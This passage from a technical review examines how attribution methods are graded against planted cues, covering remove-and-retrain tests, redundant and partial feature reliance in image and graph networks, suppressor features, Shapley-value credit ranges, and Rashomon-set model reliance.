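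Bastings and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the planted tokens must be the most important ones to the model. Filippova and Ebert describe their importance as "known with certainty". For the single-token cue, this is nearly right. The labels are random, so the cue contradicts the original label in about half of the synthetic texts, which makes that half a conflict test. With an overall accuracy of 99.7%, the network must follow the cue in at least 99.4% of the conflicts, so the cue outweighs all the other words combined. In the other half, the text and the cue agree, so accuracy can't show whether the token affects the output more than a word like "terrible" does. This probably matters little in practice, because Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they made the cue contradict the original label every time.

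The conclusion is less secure for the two-token cues. Every text in the synthetic test set contains both tokens, so a network that ignores "contoken" and uses only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%, as would one that uses only the first token of an ordered pair. Training discourages both rules, because single tokens also appear in texts that keep their original labels. But neither test set with reported accuracies contains such texts, so the scores don't show whether the networks learned to distinguish single tokens from the full cue.

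This could affect how the attribution methods are graded. Bastings and colleagues take as many top-ranked tokens as they planted and measure *precision*, the share of these that belong to the cue. One method ranks tokens by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token. On the LSTM, its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 for all six combinations of a dataset and a two-token cue. A perfect method would score about 0.5 if the network used only one of the two tokens. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because another method, gradient times input, reached 0.92 for ordered pairs in short reviews. The experimenter could test whether the network uses only one token by deleting one and checking whether the network goes back to judging the review by its other words.

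The ranking of the two methods reversed on BERT. The size of the gradient had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across the nine combinations, while gradient times input had only 0.29 to 0.59. All these results come from a single training run, so they apply to the particular networks tested more than to BERT or LSTMs in general.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to grade attribution methods on natural images, without planting a cue. Their procedure is called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

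1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing pixels at random.

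The further accuracy falls, the better the method's grade.

Retraining is meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from the images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while one trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

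The next table gives their ImageNet results when 10% of the pixels remain. In the middle column, they removed the 90% that the method ranked highest, so a good method should score low. In the right-hand column, they kept only the highest-ranked 10%, so a good method should score high.

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
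| Edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Three popular methods and the edge filter did worse than a random ranking in the removal test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, did far better. The results were similar on two other datasets, one of birds and one of food.

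The right-hand column casts doubt on these grades. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, now beats the random ranking, and VarGrad falls ten points below it. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal test because it separates the methods more clearly, but clearer separation doesn't make the test more accurate.

They also tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

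x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and its label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the shared noise η, in proportions given by d, and ε adds a little more noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

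But the original model does rely on those 12 features. It uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. If ε is independent across features, the best linear weights are proportional to

a − d(a·d)/(‖d‖² + 0.01),

which is generally nonzero even where a is zero. Removing the 12 features therefore changes the original model's predictions. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with each other. ROAR correctly finds that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but this is a fact about the data. The original model depends on them all the same.

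### When another feature takes over

Zhou and colleagues raise the central objection to retraining. If a model uses only feature x₁, and a model retrained without x₁ reaches the same accuracy with x₂, the test will wrongly indicate that x₁ was unimportant.

Let x₁ be the watermark and x₂ the tumour, and suppose both match the label in every scan. The original network responds only to the watermark. The experimenter grades three attribution methods, each highlighting a different part of the scan.

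| Highlighted and removed | What the retrained network can use | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark (correct) | The tumour | 100% |
| The tumour (wrong) | The watermark | 100% |
| An empty patch (wrong) | Either | 100% |

All three methods get the same low score, including the correct one, even though adding or removing the watermark would reverse the original network's answer on every scan.

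Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the complex features when a simple one was present, but networks trained without the simple feature still reached 100% accuracy. ROAR would therefore have rated the simple feature as unimportant, even though it was the only one the original networks used.

Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant group is gone. They remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such a group, but the drop doesn't show which of its features the original model used. They also accept that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some of the redundant features. They consider it suitable for deep networks because these let every feature contribute, but Shah and colleagues' networks are a counterexample.

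Retraining can also make partial reliance look small. Clark and colleagues trained and tested some networks with predictive watermarks and others without watermarks. The networks without watermarks scored only 2.5 points lower, but shuffling the watermarks lowered the scores of the networks trained with them by far more.

A method can also get a good ROAR grade for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps with two standard filters that have no access to the network or the images. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR grade in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other.

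The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels hold similar information, so scattered gaps are easier to fill in from their surroundings than a large hole. When Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered random pixels and 28% for one random rectangle. When they removed 90%, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seem to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

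Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map with no information about the model can get the better ROAR score. In their example, an input consists of two coin tosses and the label is the first. One attribution method correctly identifies which toss the model uses, and another always picks the first. If some models use the second toss, removing it leaves the first, which still predicts the label, so the accurate method scores worse on average. For planted cues, this means that ROAR can give a better score to a method that highlights whatever predicts the label, whether or not the network uses it.

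### Keeping the important pixels instead

Some methods with theoretical support are graded worse than random by ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this conflict to a hidden assumption. A method gets a good grade only if removing its highest-ranked pixels destroys nearly all the information about the label. A method can describe the model correctly without meeting this condition, because the model may not use every useful feature.

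They also identify a problem they call the Sign issue. Many attribution methods give a feature a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features stay in the image, where a retrained network can use them.

Suppose large windows appear in 60 of 100 pictures of buses and 40 of 100 pictures of cabs. Large windows are then evidence for a bus, so they get a positive score in the bus pictures and a negative one in the cab pictures. ROAR deletes them from the buses and leaves them on the cabs. After that, any picture with large windows must show a cab. A network that used only the windows could reach 60% accuracy before the deletion and 70% after it. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), proves that removal makes such shared features more informative.

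The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest, which would include the most strongly negative ones, gave 68.20% accuracy, well above the 63.53% for random pixels.

Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores fixes the Sign issue, but redundant features can still distort the grade. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and delete the rest. Instead of retraining in full, they retrain only the final layer of the original network, using 10% of the training images. They call this method KAFT-C and estimate that it is 100 times faster than keeping the pixels and retraining in full. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the pixels with the largest scores instead. The final grade is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better.

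On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients scored 72.48, compared with 39.48 for SmoothGrad and 26.01 for the plain gradient. It also scored highest on two other small datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 21.50 with a ResNet-50 but only 3.31 with a Swin Transformer, where a smoothed version of it scored 30.05.

There is little evidence that these grades are correct. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to perform best on theoretical grounds, and when it did, they took this as support for their tests. When it did badly on the Swin Transformer, they looked for the fault in Integrated Gradients. Their tests also delete a pixel by setting it to the same baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses for a missing feature, which may favour that method. Networks with a verified planted cue would provide an independent check.

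Keeping pixels doesn't answer the objection from Zhou and colleagues either. If the original network uses the watermark but an attribution method wrongly highlights the tumour, a network retrained on the tumour alone still reaches 100%, and the method gets a perfect score. Freezing the earlier layers reduces this risk, because the new final layer can use only what the original network extracts from the image. But Hermann and Lampinen could decode features even from untrained networks, and the new final layer is the same kind of decoder, so it may use the tumour even if the original final layer ignored it.

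### What a retrained model can show

A fall in accuracy after retraining is more informative about the original network than no fall. If the original network ignored the watermark, deleting every watermark would leave its accuracy unchanged, so the same accuracy must be possible without the cue. If careful retraining doesn't reach that accuracy, the original network was probably using the watermark.

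The retrained accuracy therefore estimates the cue-blind ceiling for data with their original labels. The estimate tends to be too low, because a better network might use the remaining features better. The experimenter should tune the retrained network as carefully as the original, train it several times and use the run that does best on validation images.

Suppose the original network is 96% accurate on two equally common classes. The experimenter deletes the cue from all training and test inputs, checks that the deletion leaves no trace of the label, and retrains.

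| Accuracy after retraining | What it shows about the original network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | It relied on the cue, unless the retraining failed | Which part of the cue it used, and whether other features also affected its outputs |
| 82% | It probably relied on the cue, and if 82% is the true ceiling, removing the cue changes at least 14% of its answers | How many more answers depend on the cue |
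| 96% | It did not need the cue to reach this accuracy | Whether it used the cue, the other features or both |
| 99% | It failed to make full use of the other features | Whether the cue misled it or the first training run simply went worse |

In the last two cases, retraining can't show whether the original network relied on the cue. The experimenter has to change the cue in that network's inputs and see whether the outputs change.

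## Partial and redundant reliance

A network that stays accurate after the experimenter removes the cue may never have used it, or it may have used the cue alongside another feature that is enough on its own, which is redundant reliance. In partial reliance, the network uses only a piece of the cue, or only one class's cue, and the experimenter mistakenly takes the whole cue as the ground truth. Accuracy can be perfect in all of these cases.

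### Three networks with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how to tell such networks apart. An experimenter collects equal numbers of pictures of cups and keys. She puts a red sticker in the corner of every cup picture and a blue one in the same corner of every key picture. She trains three networks on these pictures, and each is 98% accurate. One uses only the sticker, one uses only the object, and the either-or network uses whichever is present. She then erases the sticker, the object, both or neither from pictures and tests the networks on them.

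| Network | Both present | Sticker alone | Object alone | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker-only | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Object-only | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% | 0 |
| Either-or | 98% | 96% | 96% | 50% | −44 |

The interaction term in the last column is

I = a(both) − a(sticker) − a(object) + a(neither),

where a is the accuracy when only the features in brackets are present. For the either-or network it is 98 − 96 − 96 + 50, or −44 percentage points. The sticker adds 46 points to an otherwise empty picture but only 2 to a picture that already shows the object, and −44 is the difference between these gains. A negative interaction means that the features can replace each other. A network that needed both would score 98%, 50%, 50% and 50%, which gives +48. An interaction of zero doesn't show which feature the network uses, so the experimenter still has to look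 at the separate accuracies.

If she only removes the sticker, the either-or network's accuracy falls from 98% to 96%. In a test set of 200 pictures that is four more errors, which she could easily put down to chance. Shuffling the stickers may reveal more. About half the pictures keep a sticker of the right colour, and the network is still 98% accurate on those. On the other half the sticker and the object disagree. If the network decides these conflicts at chance, its overall accuracy is

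½ × 98% + ½ × 50% = 74%.

The result depends heavily on how the network behaves when features conflict. The next table assumes that when the network relies on one of them, it uses that feature as accurately as when the feature appears alone.

| Network | Sticker removed | Stickers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker-only | 50% | 50% |
| Object-only | 98% | 98% |
| Either-or, follows the sticker in conflicts | 96% | 51% |
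| Either-or, decides conflicts at chance | 96% | 74% |
| Either-or, follows the object in conflicts | 96% | 97% |

Removal and shuffling can hardly distinguish an either-or network that follows the object in conflicts from the object-only network. But when the picture has a sticker and no object, the either-or network is 96% accurate and the object-only network is 50% accurate. The difference would matter in use, because the sticker decides the either-or network's answer whenever the object is hidden or blurred. The experimenter therefore has to test the cue where nothing else supports an answer. Pictures of spoons would be better for this than blank ones, since they look more like the training data.

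The network that Zhou and colleagues trained on images of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds shows the same either-or pattern, but the interaction cannot be calculated without exact figures.

The correct heat map for an either-or network is not obvious. In an ordinary picture of a cup, either feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. A method based on necessity therefore gives both features almost no importance, while a method based on sufficiency gives both full importance. A method that divides a fixed total would probably split it between them. A fair test would accept any of these results and penalise only importance assigned elsewhere in the picture.

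### Two objects in one picture

Zhang and colleagues trained the network that ignored a planted object on just two images, one per class. The first image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top-left edge. The second has a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. All four objects were meant to be part of the ground truth. After training, the network classified both images correctly. They then split each image into two test images, one containing the central object and the other containing the edge object.

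| Objects shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre and edge | 100% |
| Edge only | 100% |
| Centre only | 50% |

They concluded that the network relied on the edge objects and did not use the central ones at all. This is enough for a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often networks fail to use planted features, because it comes from one network trained on two images. A network has little need to learn more than one difference to fit such a small dataset.

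The accuracies also fit a narrower rule, in which the network outputs "first class" if there is something at the top left and "second class" otherwise. A network with this rule classifies both full images and both edge-only images correctly. Neither centre-only image has anything at the top left, so it puts both in the second class and gets one right. It uses only the small rectangle, even though the edge-only test seems to confirm that it also uses the round object at the lower right.

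A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing the network's output for a blank image with its output for the round edge object alone. If the outputs are the same, the object has no effect. Comparing probabilities would also reveal any effect of the central objects that is too small to change an answer.

### A fragment of the cue

A network can tell squares from circles by detecting a single right-angled corner, since circles have none, and a small filter can do this without covering the rest of the shape. Which part of the square is enough depends on the other class. If the experimenter replaces the circles with triangles, a network that detects any sharp corner will fail, and it has to measure the angle or find some other difference.

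Scoring against the whole shape can give a correct heat map a very low score. One common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of pixels in both the heat map and the ground truth divided by the number in at least one of them. If a network uses only the four corners of a 20 by 20 pixel square, each 4 by 4, a map that marks exactly those corners scores 64/400, or 0.16, while a map that fills in the whole square scores 1.

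The experimenter can test whether the network relies on only a fragment of the cue by changing one part at a time. She might round off the corners and leave the sides, then erase the middle of each side and leave the corners. If only the rounding changes the answer, the corners are necessary. If neither change affects the answer, the network may be ignoring both fragments, or it may be able to use either, since parts of a single cue can be redundant. To find out which, she has to show each fragment alone, as with the cup and the sticker.

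### Surplus evidence in graphs

The best-documented cases come from *graph neural networks*, which work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's output can depend only on nodes up to two steps away. To test attribution methods, researchers plant a *motif*, a small fixed pattern of nodes, in a larger graph and take the motif as the ground truth.

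*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that comparing attributions to ground truth can be unfair to the attribution methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the reasons. The most important one here is redundant evidence. If the network can classify correctly after detecting part of a motif, nobody should expect an attribution method to return the whole motif.

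Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured this on BA-Shapes, a popular benchmark consisting of a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached. Each house is a square with a triangular roof, made of five nodes. The network has to classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner, or not in a house. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a trained three-layer network various pieces of the house around a left shoulder and checked its prediction. The network was right in nearly all cases when given the whole house, but also when given only the triangle or only the square.

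They also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is lower when the network is more certain.

| What the network receives | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node to be classified | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For bottom nodes, the house is clearly better than the node alone or the wider surroundings. For top nodes, the network is hardly more certain with the house than with the node alone, and for shoulder nodes, the wider surroundings do slightly better than the house. A single motif is therefore a poor choice for a ground truth shared by all three node types.

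Himmelhuber and colleagues propose trying several candidate motifs around a node and taking the one with the best combination of accuracy and low entropy as the ground truth, which favours compact pieces. This is better than assuming that the network uses the house, but it finds a sufficient piece, and the triangle and the square are each sufficient. When the input contains a whole house, the network may use either piece or both. If it uses both, taking the more compact piece as the ground truth would penalise a method that correctly marks both.

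In another benchmark, Tree-Cycle, part of the supposed ground truth cannot matter. The task is to recognise nodes that belong to a ring of six attached to a binary tree. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network whose layers they could convert into decision trees and read. Apart from the root, every node in the tree has either one neighbour or three, so a node with exactly two neighbours almost always belongs to a ring. The network uses this as a shortcut, recognising a ring node by checking whether its neighbours have two neighbours each.

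The model makes this decision in its second layer. The node on the opposite side of the ring is three steps away, so information about it can't have arrived yet. Müller and colleagues conclude that the correct explanation consists only of the neighbours of the node's neighbours. A method that marks only the two nodes two steps away would have a Jaccard score of 2/6, or 0.33, against the full ring.

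Müller and colleagues prune their decision trees by deleting any decision that they can replace without losing accuracy, so the trees can understate redundancy. If the trained network recognised a ring in two ways, the pruned version might keep only one. The trees show that a short rule is enough for perfect accuracy, but an ordinary graph network trained on the same data may rely on more than that rule.

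### A class that the network predicts by default

Redundancy can also occur between classes. In a two-class task, a network that recognises one class perfectly needs no information about the other. Faber and colleagues describe a network that predicts motif A's class by default and switches only when it detects motif B. No method can find motif A in this network's reasoning, because the network doesn't use it.

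Müller and colleagues observed this on BA-2Motifs, a benchmark in which each graph contains either a house or a ring. Their network reached 100% accuracy. Its final rule answered "house" if at least five nodes were in the state that marks part of a house, and "ring" otherwise. When they derived importance scores from the decision trees, all the nodes of a house received high scores, as they should, but in an example with a ring, only one of the ring's nodes did.

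Researchers disagree about the right attribution in the second example. Müller and colleagues, following Faber and colleagues, argue that when a network reaches its answer through a bias term, a constant it adds regardless of the input, it has used nothing in the input, so nothing should count as important. Zhou and colleagues treat the absence of a cue as legitimate evidence and accept attributions to the place where the cue could have been.

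The two sides are measuring different properties of the same network, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network gives every scan a score of −3, adds 6 if there is a watermark in the corner, and converts the score s into a probability of cancer, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability is about 5% without a watermark and about 95% with one. An unmarked scan's score comes entirely from the constant −3, so a method that divides the score among the pixels assigns nothing to any of them. Yet adding a watermark would reverse the answer, so the output does depend on the corner.

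Zhou and colleagues' view fits better if reliance means the effect of changing the cue, but it is harder to apply to graphs. A watermark has a fixed region that can be empty, but a house could be attached almost anywhere, so a missing house has no location for a method to mark. Testers can avoid this problem by grading only the class whose motif the network detects. They can identify that class by deleting the planted motif from graphs of each class. If the network still predicts "ring" after the ring is deleted, the ring was not the reason for that prediction.

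The same check works for the cups and keys. A network could answer "cup" when there is a red sticker and "key" otherwise, and its accuracy on stickers alone would still be close to 100%. Only comparing its answers with a blue sticker and with no sticker would show that it ignores the blue ones.

### Other reasons why the comparison fails

Faber and colleagues also warn that a method can pass some benchmarks without describing the network. For example, the nodes nearest to the one being classified may happen to be the motif, so a rule that marks near neighbours scores well. Personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the starting node visits them, might also score well. Chaszczewicz reports that, in a later comparison on the early synthetic datasets, simple baselines like these almost always beat the more sophisticated methods.

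Conversely, if a weak network has not learned the motif, a method that fails to find it may be right. The architecture can also force a network to process nodes outside the motif, even when it has learned the task, because each layer mixes in information from all of a node's neighbours. The true explanation then extends beyond the planted motif.

Benchmarks made from real data have these problems too. MUTAG is a dataset of molecules, some of which cause mutations, and several papers treated a nitro group (NO₂) as the correct explanation for why they do. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't distinguish the two classes. Their simple rule, which counts how many neighbours atoms have, reaches 89% accuracy, about the same as a trained graph network. Part of the confusion arose because several papers used a larger dataset, Mutagenicity,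 but called it MUTAG.

Faber and colleagues designed three synthetic benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls. According to Chaszczewicz, no attribution method mastered all three. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a synthetic graph generator for the same purpose. They also changed the scoring for cases with several valid explanations, comparing an attribution with each one and keeping the highest Jaccard score.

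This protects a method from losing points when the network uses a different valid explanation from the one the tester had in mind. But it also means the test can't show which explanation the network uses, for example when the sticker and the object are both on the list and cover the same number of pixels.

| Highlighted | Network that uses only the sticker | Either-or network |
|---|---|---|
| The sticker | 1 (correct) | 1 (incomplete) |
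| The object | 1 (wrong) | 1 (incomplete) |
| Both | 0.5 (half wrong) | 0.5 (correct) |

Both networks get the same scores because the formula doesn't depend on the network. For the either-or network, the most complete answer gets the lowest score. Adding the combination of both features to the list would raise that score to 1, but it would also give a score of 1 to a method that marks both features when the network uses only one. Agarwal and colleagues note that a trained network may capture only one of several possible rationales, or a different one altogether. The tester therefore has to find out which rationale the network uses before choosing the ground truth.

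More recently, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, also criticised evaluations in chemistry for relying on artificial datasets and on data-derived measures that aren't directly linked to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They offer a benchmark of real molecules, which makes the task more realistic but, as MUTAG shows, doesn't establish what a trained network uses.

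### Features that clean up other features

So far the ground truth has been too large, because the network used less than the experimenter planted. It can also be too small if it leaves out *suppressors*, which are features that have no relation to the label but help a model by removing noise from a feature that is related to it. The 12 signal-free features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data are suppressors.

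Two features are enough to show the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let η be random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The inputs are

x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η.

x₁ could be the brightness of a corner that may have a watermark, and x₂ the brightness of the wall beside it. Both vary with the lighting, η. The wall's brightness alone doesn't help predict the label, but a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly and has 100% accuracy. If the experimenter sets x₂ to 0, its average, the model has only x₁ to use, and its accuracy falls to 69%. If she sets x₁ to 0 instead, it falls to 50%. The interaction is 100 − 69 − 50 + 50, or +31 points, so the two features work together, whereas the cup and the sticker replaced each other.

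An attribution method that gives x₂ some importance is therefore describing the model correctly, but a tester who takes the ground truth from correlations with the label would count this as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that relying on features independent of the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen pictures, can only harm performance, and that the importance of these features should fall to zero as accuracy rises. This is right for the border, which is unrelated to everything else in the picture, but wrong for x₂, which is related to x₁ even though it is unrelated to the label.

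The same problem affects the joint effective region. Zhou and colleagues write that features outside it "absolutely cannot contribute" to a network's high accuracy. Label reassignment guarantees that an accurate network uses the region, but the network may also use features outside it. For example, the centre of one of their bird photographs could be dark because they darkened it, or because it shows a dark bird or an evening sky. A network can distinguish these cases more accurately by comparing the centre with the edges. A map that gives some importance to the edges may then be correct, although under the test almost all of the importance should fall inside the darkened circle.

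A watermark of white letters causes less trouble, because the network can detect the letters by their shape, however bright the rest of the photograph is. For the other artefacts, the experimenter can leave the region unchanged and brighten, darken or replace everything around it. If the predictions change, they depend on the surroundings. She would still have to rule out that they changed only because the altered picture was unlike the training photographs, for example by using the surroundings from another training photograph with similar lighting.

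### Dividing credit between the cue and the rest

When r is above 0.5, a network may use the original features as well as the cue, so Zhou and colleagues needed a standard for how much importance the cue should receive. They chose the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join.

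Here the players are C, the features inside the cue's region, and O, the original features outside it. The payoff is accuracy. With two players there are only two orders, so the values are

v(C) = ½ [a(C) − a(∅) + a(C ∪ O) − a(O)],

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(∅) + a(C ∪ O) − a(C)],

where a(C) is the accuracy with only C available, a(∅) the accuracy with neither and a(C ∪ O) the accuracy with both. In the invented example, the rule gives sensible results. The sticker-only network's 48 points above chance all go to the sticker, the object-only network's all go to the object, and the either-or network's divide into 24 and 24.

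Zhou and colleagues measure a(C) by taking a picture x, picking at random another picture x′ that has the same C, and checking whether the network's prediction for x matches the label of x′. The idea is that a network with access only to C couldn't distinguish x from x′. They do this instead of blacking out the rest of the picture, because that would produce an image unlike those the network was trained on. They define a(O) in the same way, using pictures that share O.

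For two balanced classes, a perfectly predictive cue and a network with accuracy p, the range follows in four steps:

1. With nothing in common between x and x′, the prediction matches at chance, so a(∅) = 0.5.
2. With everything in common, a(C ∪ O) = p. All pictures with the same C also have the same label, so a(C) = p.
3. The original features predict the new label with probability r at best, so a(O) ≤ r.
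4. Substituting these gives v(C) = ½ [2p − 0.5 − a(O)] and v(O) = ½ [a(O) − 0.5]. Their sum is p − 0.5, and the cue's share of it is (2p − 0.5 − a(O)) / (2p − 1).

Since a(O) is at most r, the cue's share is at least

(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1),

which is 1.5 − r for a perfect network. At r = 0.5 the cue should get all the importance, and at r = 0.8 at least 70%.

All 120 of Zhou and colleagues' networks were over 95% accurate, so they used the range for perfect networks. For watermarks, SHAP's scores fell clearly as r rose. The plain gradient method also followed the expected range, but only on pictures that had the watermark. The other artefacts showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues call this concerning, but it is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. SHAP divides up the network's output for one picture, while their range divides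 up accuracy across a dataset, and the same axioms can give different answers for different payoffs.

They had also expected the cue to get less credit when the species were easy to tell apart, since a(O) should then be closer to r, but they found no clear difference between easy and hard pairs. Their definition implies no difference for a perfect network. Two pictures with the same original features received their new labels independently, so the labels agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². A perfect network always predicts the label of x, so its prediction matches the label of x′ with the same probability. This determines a(O), and therefore the cue's share, regardless of how easy the species are to tell apart.

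| r | Lower limit for the cue's share | Exact share for a perfect network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

### Where the division ignores the network

The last row exposes the limit of the method. At r = 1 no label has changed, and the cue and the object both predict it perfectly. Every picture with a red sticker shows a cup, and every picture of a cup has a red sticker. Whether x and x′ share the sticker or the object, they have the same label, so a(C) and a(O) both equal p. The two Shapley values are then

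v(C) = v(O) = ½ (p − 0.5),

and each feature gets half the credit, whichever one the network uses.

| Network (98% accurate) | Credit from measured accuracies: sticker / object | Credit under Zhou and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker-only | 48 / 0 | 24 / 24 |
| Object-only | 0 / 48 | 24 / 24 |
| Either-or | 24 / 24 | 24 / 24 |

The definition uses only the network's predictions on pictures from the dataset, where the sticker always matches the object, so it doesn't measure what the network would do with a sticker and no object. Zhou and colleagues notice part of this. They call the result a(C) = p somewhat counter-intuitive and a mechanical consequence of the calculation, and they leave open whether it is reasonable.

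The range can lead a tester to reject a correct heat map. If a network trained at r = 1 uses only the object, a faithful method gives the sticker 0% of the importance. This is below the range's minimum of 50%, so the method appears to violate the Shapley axioms. A method that always splits its scores evenly between the sticker and the object would pass with every network.

When r is below 1, the cue-blind ceiling (the best accuracy possible without the cue) limits how far an accurate network can ignore the cue. When r = 1, the ceiling is 100%, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network relies on the cue. The experimenter has to change the sticker and measure the response, even though every conflict this creates is new to the network.

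## Setting the weights by hand and other routes to a stronger guarantee

Equally accurate models can use different features (the Rashomon effect), so training data alone do not determine which features a trained network uses. An experimenter can respond by studying every accurate model at once, or by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training them.

### The range of reliance among good models

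Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study what they call a Rashomon set. It contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, which in the example below is just the share of wrong answers. For a single model f, they define *model reliance* on a feature as

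MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

Here e_orig is the ordinary loss, and e_switch is the loss when each input takes the feature's value from another, randomly chosen input. An MR of 1 means no reliance, and an MR of 2 means the loss doubles. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set.

This is the shuffle test written as a ratio. The ratio is undefined for a perfect network, whose ordinary loss is zero, so the difference between the two losses, which Fisher and colleagues also allow, is often more practical for planted cues. They average over all possible pairings of inputs instead of shuffling once. This takes little compute for a fixed watermark, because each scan has only two versions, so two predictions per scan cover every pairing.

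Suppose half of the scans in a collection have the label "cancer". The watermark agrees with the label 98% of the time and the tumour 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. There are four kinds of scan, so 16 rules are possible. The four best are:

| Answer "cancer" if the scan has | Error | Error with watermarks switched | Reliance on the watermark | Reliance on the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
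| a watermark | 2% | 50% | 25 | 1 |
| a tumour or a watermark | 11% | 35% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| a tumour and a watermark | 11% | 35% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| a tumour | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2.5 |

If ε is 10 percentage points, the Rashomon set consists of the first three rules, and reliance on the watermark ranges from 3.2 to 25. The lower end is well above 1, so every good rule needs the watermark. If ε is 20 points, the tumour rule joins the set and the lower end falls to 1. The lower end would also be 1 if the tumour agreed with the label as often as the watermark did. The method cannot guarantee that a good rule ignores the tumour. The last column shows that reliance on the tumour starts at 1 in both sets, so a good rule can do without the tumour but may still use it.

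With 16 rules, an experimenter can check them all. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. *VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can now list complete Rashomon sets for decision trees and some additive models, but can obtain only incomplete samples for neural networks. Even an incomplete set can reveal substitutes. Across the pool of good models in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), correlated features 599 and 600 received similar importance scores and seemed nearly interchangeable.

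Label reassignment gives a lower limit for neural networks without any search. After the switch, a scan's watermark comes from another scan and contains no information about the label. The network therefore can't be right more often than the cue-blind ceiling p*, and its switched error is at least 1 − p*. For any network with accuracy p,

MR(f) ≥ (1 − p*) / (1 − p).

Whatever its architecture, any network that is 95% accurate has a reliance of at least 10 when p* is 50% and at least 4 when p* is 80%.

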